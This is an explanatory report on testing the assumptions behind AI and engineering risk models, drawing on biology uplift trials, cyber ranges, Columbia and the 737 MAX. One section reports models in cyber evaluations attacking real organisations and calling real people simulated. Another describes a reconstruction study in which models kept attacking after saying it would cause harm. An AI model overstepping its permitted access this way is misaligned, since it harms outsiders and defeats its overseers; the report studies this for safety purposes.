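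*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial. The researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks representing stages in producing a virus, and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt them. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

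The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The test is independent because it uses neither a threat model's predictions nor the benchmark scores behind them.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they found, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

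After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers did a post hoc analysis that combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, so the help may have got people further without enabling many more of them to finish.

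The figure of 1.4 would be easy to misuse in a threat model. Someone who applied it to three tasks in a row would conclude that language models make completing all three nearly 2.9 times as likely, whereas the researchers estimate 1.3 for the three core tasks together. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 1.4 describes a hypothetical typical task, but the researchers' model also allows for some people being better than others at all the tasks.

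In written work, by contrast, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The language models often did better on their own than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in the laboratory, where 40% of the language-model group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine.

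The trial tested the tasks separately, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so it doesn't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because language models and people's skill at using them are both improving.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The trial's result may reflect laboratory work's dependence on practical skill that nobody can learn from text, or it may reflect poor advice from the language models of 2025. A threat model needs to distinguish these explanations, because better models would fix the advice but might not help much with practical skill.

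Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, worked with researchers at RAND, a research institute, on *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They looked for the answer in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on one task that begins with choices people can make entirely on a computer and continues with laboratory work.

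In the language-model group, 60 people requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so the laboratory work appeared to have stopped most of the others. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had made all the right choices in their last attempt, and that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. The success rate for the laboratory work could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), compared with 12 out of 56 (21%) on the original count.

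The new figures also change what the trial implies about future models. On the new count, the 60 people had a 0.48 chance of making the right choices, and those who did had a 0.41 chance of completing the laboratory work, which gives the observed success rate of 0.20. If a better model raised the chance of making the right choices to 0.9 (an invented figure) and nothing else changed, the success rate would be 0.37. This estimate may be too high, because people who were misled by bad advice might also have been less capable in the laboratory.

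Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they think a new trial could show a larger effect. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with these models. That month, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than exam questions are, but they test the model's interpretation, not whether a novice can act on it.

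### Cyber ranges without defenders

A cyber range is a practice network on which people or AI systems can rehearse attacks. The attacker has to complete the steps in order on the same network, so a range shows how the steps work together, which separate tests of each skill can't do.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports tests of both individual skills and a complete attack, using a language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. On expert-level puzzles that test individual skills, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. If an attack needed ten such skills in a row and the results were independent, the model would have about a 4% chance of success. But it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Multiplying puzzle scores is a poor way to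 predict this result because the steps and the puzzles aren't equally difficult, and the model can presumably retry a step that fails.

Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. A later version soon did better, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It completed the attack in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. The earlier version had failed on the other range, which simulates industrial equipment. AISI didn't treat that failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network.

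AISI says its ranges are easier targets than many real networks. They have no active defenders and lack common defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would trigger an alarm. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but it can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Anyone who uses the range result for the whole attack in a threat model is assuming that the attacker always gets in and avoids detection.

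Records of real attacks suggest that detection matters a lot. Murray and colleagues cite a 2024 article titled *44% of ransomware attacks stopped during lateral movement*, which is when an attacker spreads from one machine to others. If defenders stopped the same share of attacks like the one on AISI's range, a success rate of 60% would fall to about 34%. This estimate is rough because the article predates the current models, and defenders might catch a model more often if its earlier tasks had never required stealth, or less often if someone told it to avoid detection. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks to learn more.

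Particular estimates can also be tested against records of attacks. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts that certain groups will each carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI systems have mastered a benchmark called BountyBench. The researchers think the increase would be large enough for security companies to notice. But it would be hard to attribute an increase to one level of AI capability, because language models and patterns of attack are both constantly changing.

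### How experts supply the missing numbers

Most steps have not been tested in a trial or on a range, so modellers ask experts for estimates. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert makes an estimate alone, the group discusses the results, the experts revise their estimates, and the modellers combine the revised figures. For every quantity, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those limits. IDEA is a form of the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists that method's principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

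Collecting expert estimates for a threat model is slow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a panel of nine cybersecurity experts, chosen for convenience. One model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, has ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates with reasons. Completing one model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

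Each time the computer samples from the experts' ranges, it takes all the figures from one randomly chosen expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others too. If the modellers mixed figures from different experts, high and low estimates would often cancel out, and the final range would be too narrow.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates of the risk without AI. They sent him 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, which suggests that he read the material critically and could recognise a large error. The test doesn't show that the other nine were right, and it involved only one reviewer.

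A better check is to score experts' predictions against a result they haven't seen. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict the outcome of the novice trial.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
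|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, though the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. The virologists also greatly overestimated how many people would succeed with only the internet, so part of their error was unrelated to AI.

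The median forecasts for the full sample imply that language models would make success 2.25 times as likely. This is higher than the observed ratio but within the trial's confidence interval. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed, but the evidence that they overestimated language models' relative benefit is weaker.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's result. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without. The forecasters thus believed that the tested step affects the total risk, but less than proportionally, since a fivefold increase in the success rate only about doubled their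 estimate.

Nobody will be able to score these risk forecasts in the same way, because if 2028 passes without such an outbreak, a forecast of 0.2% will score only slightly better than one of 0.3%. A good score on the novice trial is some reason to trust a forecaster's other estimates, but the trial covers only one step in the chain.

### Why nine experts are not nine independent sources

Averaging several experts' estimates reduces error if their mistakes are unrelated. If they have read the same reports, they are likely to make the same mistakes. For n equally reliable experts whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average is only as accurate as that of m independent experts, where

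m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With nine experts and a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, m is 1.8, and adding more experts of the same kind could never raise it above 2. Modellers therefore gain more from adding someone with different evidence, such as an investigator of real attacks, than from adding another reader of the same benchmark results.

Every group's median forecast for the novice trial was too high in both conditions, so averaging the groups would not have corrected the error. A survey can't show whether the groups shared this error because they had read the same material, but all of them knew that language models were doing well on written biology tests.

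Discussion makes estimates more alike too. After Parry and colleagues' forecasters had seen the trial's result and one another's predictions, their estimates of the outbreak risk covered a much narrower range. Some of that narrowing is justified, because they had all learned something true, but some may have come from people moving towards the group, which would make the forecast look more certain than the evidence supports. A modeller who wants to know how much experts disagree should keep their first, private estimates.

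Replacing people with language models makes the problem worse. To save time, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and personalities. When they gave the simulated experts two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, the resulting estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the method is consistent, but a false belief the model learned in training could affect all five experts. Murray and colleagues point out that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They want to register predictions in advance and compare them with trials of how much AI helps attackers.

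### Assuming the worst until a test exists

A company that waits for evidence about every step may act too late. METR's post, by a researcher who helped run the novice trial, says setting up the trial took four people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. It also covered only one threat, novices doing laboratory work. Studying whether AI helps teams of experts would be harder, because it is difficult to recruit experts and to define success at new research.

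METR recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary. Software that detects dangerous requests can take months to build, and using it early gives developers time to reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions it blocks. METR also suggests deciding in advance which trial results would require the safeguards, so that outside reviewers could check whether a company kept to its decision.

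In the meantime, a team can set the chance of success for any untested step to 1, the worst case. In the four-step example, if only the third step has been tested, the total becomes 1 × 1 × 0.05 × 1, or 0.05. This is ten times the earlier estimate of 0.005, but it no longer depends on guesses about the other three steps. It holds even if the steps depend on one another, because an attack can't succeed more often than any of its necessary steps. It does require that the test subjects be at least as capable as real attackers, and that attackers have no way to bypass the tested step.

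In the nuclear models described earlier, a pessimistic value in one part didn't guarantee a pessimistic result. In a simple chain of probabilities, it does at least make the total more pessimistic, because raising any of them can only raise the product. Each probability also has an upper limit of 1, but the number of attackers and the damage they do have no such limit, so a team still has to justify those figures in some other way.

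Easy tests can support a similar argument. Until recently, language models did worse than experts on written biology tests, and companies could use this as evidence against a serious risk. The argument assumed only that a model with low scores would not provide much practical help, not that high scores led to such help. Similarly, a model that fails to take over an undefended network will probably fail against a defended one, if the testers gave it enough time and computing power. Once models pass these tests, the argument no longer works, and a team has to run a more realistic test or assume that the step succeeds.

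If planners make the worst-case assumption that every untested step will succeed, many harmless systems will look dangerous, and researchers will lose access to useful tools. The novice trial suggests that people who expected benchmark scores to carry over fully to the laboratory overestimated how much mid-2025 models could help beginners. But that result applies only to those models and users, so it is a weak reason to relax the assumption for a much more capable model.

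METR accepts that a company may sometimes release a model before running the trial, if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the company can tighten its safeguards later. A company that lets anyone download the model can't do this, because it can't recall the copies if the trial goes badly.

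## Accidents and incidents traced to untested assumptions

If planners act on an untested assumption, an accident may be its first test. Investigators then work out what the planners believed, why they believed it and whether they could have checked it. Their reports describe real outcomes that no safety team would have staged, but they are biased evidence of how often untested assumptions fail.

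### Columbia and the Crater tool

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. They had to estimate the damage before re-entry, when the shuttle would depend on its heat shield.

Boeing's analysts used a tool called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles on the shuttle's underside. According to the investigation board's report, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, Crater suited debris of about 3 cubic inches, and engineers had normally used it for small pieces of ice. The larger of the analysts' two estimates of the foam's size was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the volume Crater suited. The board's best estimate was about 1,200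 cubic inches, or 400 times that volume.

Crater predicted that the foam had gone deeper than the full thickness of a tile, but the engineers discounted this result because they knew that Crater left out the stronger lower layer of each tile and had overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles. In relying on those tests, they assumed that Crater would also overestimate the damage from debris hundreds of times larger, which nobody had tested.

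The wing's front edge was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon, so the analysts used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 by firing ice at it. The formula predicted that debris striking at more than 15 degrees would break through. One of the paths the analysts calculated for the foam struck the wing edge at 21 degrees, but they judged that the foam would not break through at that angle because it is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody analysed the wing edge further, and the mission's managers never received a full account of the assumptions.

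Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The board concluded that the foam had breached the wing edge. That July, investigators fired foam at a test wing and punched a hole in it, as Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) reports.

NASA could have run such a test years earlier, when it still had time to change the fuel tank. During the flight, it could have sought images of the wing from orbit, which could have shown damage without relying on either formula. Engineers and managers requested images three times, but senior managers decided not to pursue the requests.

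The board's findings in Spaceflight Now describe NASA's tools, including Crater, as inadequate for assessing this kind of damage. The board also found that the wing edge resisted impacts much better than its specification required. The engineers were therefore right to think the edge was tough, but they didn't know whether it could withstand this impact.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) points out that the shuttle's original specification ruled out any shedding of foam. Foam came off on earlier flights anyway, but the shuttles landed safely, so it seemed harmless. On one recent flight, a piece from a similar place had hit a booster rocket instead of the wing. Anyone who believed foam was no threat would have correctly predicted that flight's safe return, but the return was very weak evidence about what foam would do to the wing. The Board's *Report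 Volume I* (2003) criticises NASA for relying on past success instead of testing to find out why the shuttle was not performing as specified.

### The 737 MAX and the missing alerts

Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner a system called MCAS, which automatically pushes the nose down if a sensor indicates that the aircraft is pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. In its safety assessment, Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS doing this when it shouldn't as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

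The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later examined how Boeing had reached this judgement in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act immediately to correct it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed this assumption in its guidance, and Boeing applied the assumption to the flight controls of all its models.

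Boeing had also tested the assumption with pilots in a flight simulator. The testers moved the simulated aircraft's stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see a control wheel turn and the nose drop, and could feel that the control column needed more force. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots reassess it in a simulator and kept the same category.

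In these simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser without simulating what might have caused it to move. If a faulty sensor activated MCAS, it would also make the control column shake to warn of a stall and trigger alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The tests were independent in the sense that Boeing observed pilots directly instead of inferring their behaviour from the hazard assessment. But the pilots faced an easier situation than the one Boeing wanted to know about, like drivers whose reactions are timed when they know an obstacle is coming.

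On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX with a faulty sensor reading crashed into the Java Sea. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the pilots had fully countered all but the last few. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed after a similar fault. Its pilots seem to have cut power to the stabiliser, as Boeing's procedure required, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance. They apparently restored the power shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

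The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots' responses. It asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and to have manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure. AINonline's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, on the gap between the assumed responses and what the crews did. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had already called for better ways to validate such assumptions.

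Boeing could have repeated the simulator test with a faulty sensor and all the alerts it triggers, but a test with only a few crews might have missed the problem. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, eventually cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. Suppose that 80% of crews would cope (an invented figure). Three test crews would then all cope about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and the assumption would appear to hold. Also measuring how long each crew took to identify the problem would make the test more informative, because the hazard assessment assumed that crews would act immediately, not just that they would land safely.

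### Cyber tests that reached real people

In 2026, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that language models had acted against real targets during tests of the models' ability to attack computer systems. Anthropic had assumed that its tests were sealed off from the internet. AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet and assumed that the models would not use the connection to target outsiders.

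Anthropic checked its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

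Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the tests as they ran, could have revealed the problem sooner. In at least one incident the connection was direct, so trying to open an outside website from the test machine would probably have revealed it.

The review also relied on a false assumption, because Anthropic had searched only the runs it believed could have reached the internet. In August, it found others it had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further incidents of similar severity.

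On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had allowed internet access so that models could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models but did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. In ten of 122 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and its reasoning described real people as simulated.

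In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to tamper with a real open-source software project, but its maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the model to believe it could not complete the task within the rules. The error doesn't fully explain its behaviour, because it also broke the rules when the instructions were correct. AISI could have tried the exercise first with a simulated internet, or had someone watch the runs live.

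### Whether the models believed their own explanation

A language model shows simulation awareness when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its surroundings are simulated. This differs from evaluation awareness, because a model can know it is being tested and still recognise that a website it reaches is real.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, because the models had described their targets as simulated. If that explanation is right, giving models accurate information should largely prevent such incidents. In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, saying it should not have relied only on their statements.

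Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from one incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence as real after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. It even took the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged.

Anthropic's researchers also edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then let Mythos 5 continue. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

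Timing also mattered. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of trials if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since then. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue whatever it is already doing and interprets new evidence accordingly.

### Rebuilding the AISI incident in a simulator

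Mythos 5 had wrongly claimed to be in a simulator. AISI wanted to know why it had acted as it did, but could not safely repeat the incident with real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., November 2026) describes a simulation of the incident in which another language model generated the outside world's responses.

The researchers used a standard feature of long tasks, in which software replaces the earlier record of the work with a summary. They generated a summary of the work up to just before a harmful step, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the software's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns and separately asked it direct questions about the situation.

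With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked.

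The difference between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models clearly contradicted themselves. The researchers had also replaced misleading words such as "persona" in the original summary before adding anything, so even their starting point differed slightly from the situation in the incident.

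The added statements were true of the original incident, but nobody was at risk in the reconstruction. A model that noticed this might continue because it correctly believed it could do no harm. It would then appear to behave just like a model willing to harm real people, so the researchers needed to know how often models recognised the simulation.

A second experiment measured this with 100 invented scenarios in which a model had already failed at a cybersecurity task and could attack an outsider to make progress. The experiment recorded how often each model attempted the most serious action, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tools' responses were fabricated.

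| Model | Attempted the most serious action | Stated that tool responses were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the reconstructed incident because its simulation awareness was too high for them to trust the results, which they reported in an appendix instead. This was sensible, but the main text gives no cut-off for exclusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in the analysis. The measure also misses any model that recognises a simulation without stating it in its output. Among the OpenAI models, awareness rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. If that continues, this method will work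 less well for the newest models, the ones safety teams most need to test.

Simulation awareness could make a model look more dangerous than it is, whereas evaluation awareness could make it look safer. Mythos 5 said in only 2% of runs that its values might be being tested, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Their lower attack rates may therefore reflect better values or better recognition of tests, and the researchers can't tell how much each contributed. Checking whether a test environment looks realistic, as described earlier, addresses only part of this problem.

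### How much a simulated attack proves

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. In the July incident, a model said that real people were simulated and acted against them. OpenAI has also reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal use of models on real work. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore not strong evidence that it is in one, or that it would behave better in a real setting.

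Anthropic is more cautious about its own reconstruction, in which two newer models took harmful actions only after their output correctly identified the environment as simulated. It is therefore unsure how far the results apply to real situations.

AISI's recommendation makes sense for deciding whether a model is capable of such behaviour, but simulated rates are a poor guide to how often it would happen. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Mythos 5 was also the worst of the three in AISI's scenarios, but the rates for the other two were 1% or less. The tests used different tasks and definitions of harm, and presumably differed in how convincing they were. In AISI's original exercise, Mythos 5 took any unauthorised action in only nine of its 43 runs, a lower rate than in either simulation.

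### Failures without a denominator

Investigators report on untested assumptions that failed, but usually not on those that held. Consider a hypothetical set of 1,000 projects that each rely on one important assumption, which 900 of them never test. Nine of those 900 have an accident, as does one of the 100 that tested the assumption. Nine of the ten accident reports would then involve an untested assumption, even though the accident rate is 1% in both groups. To learn how much testing helps, a researcher would also need to count the projects that had no accident.

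The AI incidents are unusual because the organisations could count all their runs, but Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 don't give the rate at which a model attacks real systems when it has the chance. The total includes runs in which the model may never have been able to reach the internet, and the first search missed some runs in which it could. Boeing used its assumption about pilots on all its aircraft models, but the accident reports don't show how often crews on the other models responded as assumed.

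In hindsight, the engineers' use of Crater outside its range stands out in the Columbia accident, but Crater modelled damage to tiles and the hole was in the wing edge. The analysts had also estimated the foam's size and speed from poor film, and those estimates later proved remarkably accurate. Before the accident, nobody could have known which of these judgements would be wrong. A report that focuses on the one that failed makes the right check look more obvious than it was.

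The Columbia board warned that many investigations stop once they identify the part that broke and the person closest to it. People then fix the part, replace or retrain the person, and believe they have solved the problem. The board gave as much weight to NASA's history, budget and culture as to the foam. Similarly, a company that only closed the internet connection in its cyber tests would prevent a repeat of the 2026 incidents in those tests, but would not learn why its models had ignored signs that their targets were real.

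A team can still use case reports to choose which assumptions to examine, since each one shows that a particular kind of assumption can fail. Near misses are also useful for this and do less harm. The Lion Air crew who landed safely told an engineer about several of the alerts they had seen, and their aircraft crashed on its next flight. Comparing their experience with Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond immediately could have cast doubt on that assumption before anyone died.

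## Outside review, and the order in which a team can run its checks

The Columbia board and the NTSB examined NASA's and Boeing's assumptions only after people had died. A safety team can ask outsiders to examine its model before relying on the predictions. People often call such an assessment "independent" because the reviewers did not build the model, but this does not mean that their evidence is independent.

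### Reviews without tests, and tests without reviewers

FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would act immediately if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. Boeing therefore had an outside body's agreement, but no additional observations of pilots facing several alerts at once. A reviewer can still catch some errors just by reading. The expert who reviewed Murray and colleagues' probabilities objected to all three that they had falsified, without measuring anything.

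A test can also be independent without an outsider. An Anthropic engineer could have tried to open a website from a machine that was supposedly sealed off from the internet. The result would not have depended on what anyone at Anthropic or its contractor believed about the network.

In their smart-home study, Zhan and colleagues combined an independent test with outside review by filming real lamps to check a simulator that other people had built. If a team can do only one, an independent test usually tells it more about an assumption it has already identified. Outsiders are more useful for noticing assumptions that nobody has written down, since people who have worked with a model for years may have stopped seeing them as assumptions.

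### The EU's credibility assessment

The European Union legally requires document review for some simulators. A manufacturer of fully automated vehicles needs official approval for each type of driving system, and it can use simulated tests as part of its evidence. Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how the manufacturer must show that its simulators are credible.

The manufacturer must justify its modelling assumptions and explain how they limit what the simulator can do. It must run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and parameters to see which affect the output most. It also states how closely simulated and real results should agree, and defends that tolerance. If the results remain uncertain, it must add safety margins. All this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority assesses.

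These demands are sensible, but a manufacturer could meet them without testing any assumption independently. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose one or more of several ways to validate a simulator, from checking the sensor, brake and weather models separately to checking the complete system. If it checks only the complete system, errors that cancel each other out can go unnoticed. The manufacturer must also estimate how much uncertainty its assumptions create, and the suggested method is to compare different modelling approaches. Two approaches that share a false assumption would agree, as the two smart-home simulators did.

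Under the regulation's heading "Independent validation results", the authority must assess the manufacturer's documents and "may" carry out physical tests of the complete simulator, so only outside review is compulsory. Separate rules require tests of the vehicle itself, for example of whether it can avoid a stationary obstacle that appears when the car ahead swerves away. These tests can reveal a danger that the simulator failed to predict, but only in the situations they cover.

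*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for cars that park themselves and made it possible to approve them in unlimited numbers, but left the credibility assessment unchanged. A United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems, also on EUR-Lex, has an annex of credibility principles with nearly the same title, so the approach extends beyond driverless cars.

### Relying on a supplier's word

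A carmaker often assembles a simulator from models that different suppliers built. Suppliers can compile their models so that the carmaker can run them without seeing how they work. This protects trade secrets but makes the suppliers' claims hard to check. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) reviewed four frameworks for assessing models, including NASA's standard and one from their own institute, along with the EU regulation. They describe the frameworks as largely declarative, meaning that a model's credibility rests on what its builders report, and others have few ways to verify it. They consider the regulation a useful baseline but too general and qualitative.

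They also object that all five approaches assess each model separately, while engineers use models in combination. Errors that are acceptable in each model can add up. If four models pass their results along a chain and each overstates its output by 5% (an invented figure), the final result will be about 22% too high. This criticism is slightly unfair to the EU regulation, which allows a manufacturer to validate combinations of models. But the regulation gives no method for calculating how the errors in separately approved models combine, and real data on the complete system may not exist early in the design.

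Barbedienne and colleagues reviewed methods without trying any themselves, and they conclude that none of them solves the problem. They suggest replacing one model with a cruder version and observing how much the final output changes. (Removing the model would leave the next one without inputs.) In a driving simulator, engineers could replace a detailed tyre model with a single value for grip. If the car still stops in time in every scenario, the details of the tyre model probably don't affect the decision. This test shows which models deserve attention, but not whether they are accurate.

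### What AI companies promise about their threat models

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their systems. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. One criterion was whether a framework provides for third parties to validate the company's risk models, which include what this account calls threat models.

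| Score for third-party validation of risk models | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon |
| 10% | Microsoft |
| 0% | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, Cohere |

On this scale, 50% means a framework covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. Anthropic earned its score by saying it expected its security audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling. It made no similar statement about its main risk domains.

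The grades describe what companies have written, not what they do. A company might have its threat models reviewed without mentioning it, or promise a review that never happens. The graders also have connections to the subject, since they work or worked at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and Murray led the work on quantitative threat models described earlier. They publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check their reasoning. Anthropic's grade is for a version from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

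The criterion concerns who examines the risk models, so even a score of 100% would not show that anyone had tested an assumption. Another criterion deals more directly with evidence. It covers whether a company uses the results of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to update its risk models. No company scored above 10% on this criterion.

### Tying each check to a claim

A reviewer who asks whether a simulator is "credible" may get a long document and still not know whether to trust a particular result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. It recommends that researchers state which decision a simulation supports, which driving system and conditions it covers, what they will compare the simulation with, and how close the match must be.

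The decision matters because a simulator can be good enough for choosing between two programs but not for deciding whether either is safe, as in the robot navigation study.

Lambertenghi and colleagues break the problem into a causal chain. A difference between simulation and reality may change how the car behaves, which may turn a pass into a failure. Each link needs its own evidence. A more realistic image may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can change the verdict if the car only just stops in time. Only 61 of the 235 studies surveyed used more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy and driving behaviour. Even those may not have traced a difference all the way to a verdict, and the survey couldn't establish how many did.

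Most of the studies (179) tried to reduce a difference between simulation and reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that reducing the difference doesn't make what remains acceptable. Outsiders would struggle to repeat much of the work, since 188 studies reported no public code, data or other materials.

### A working order

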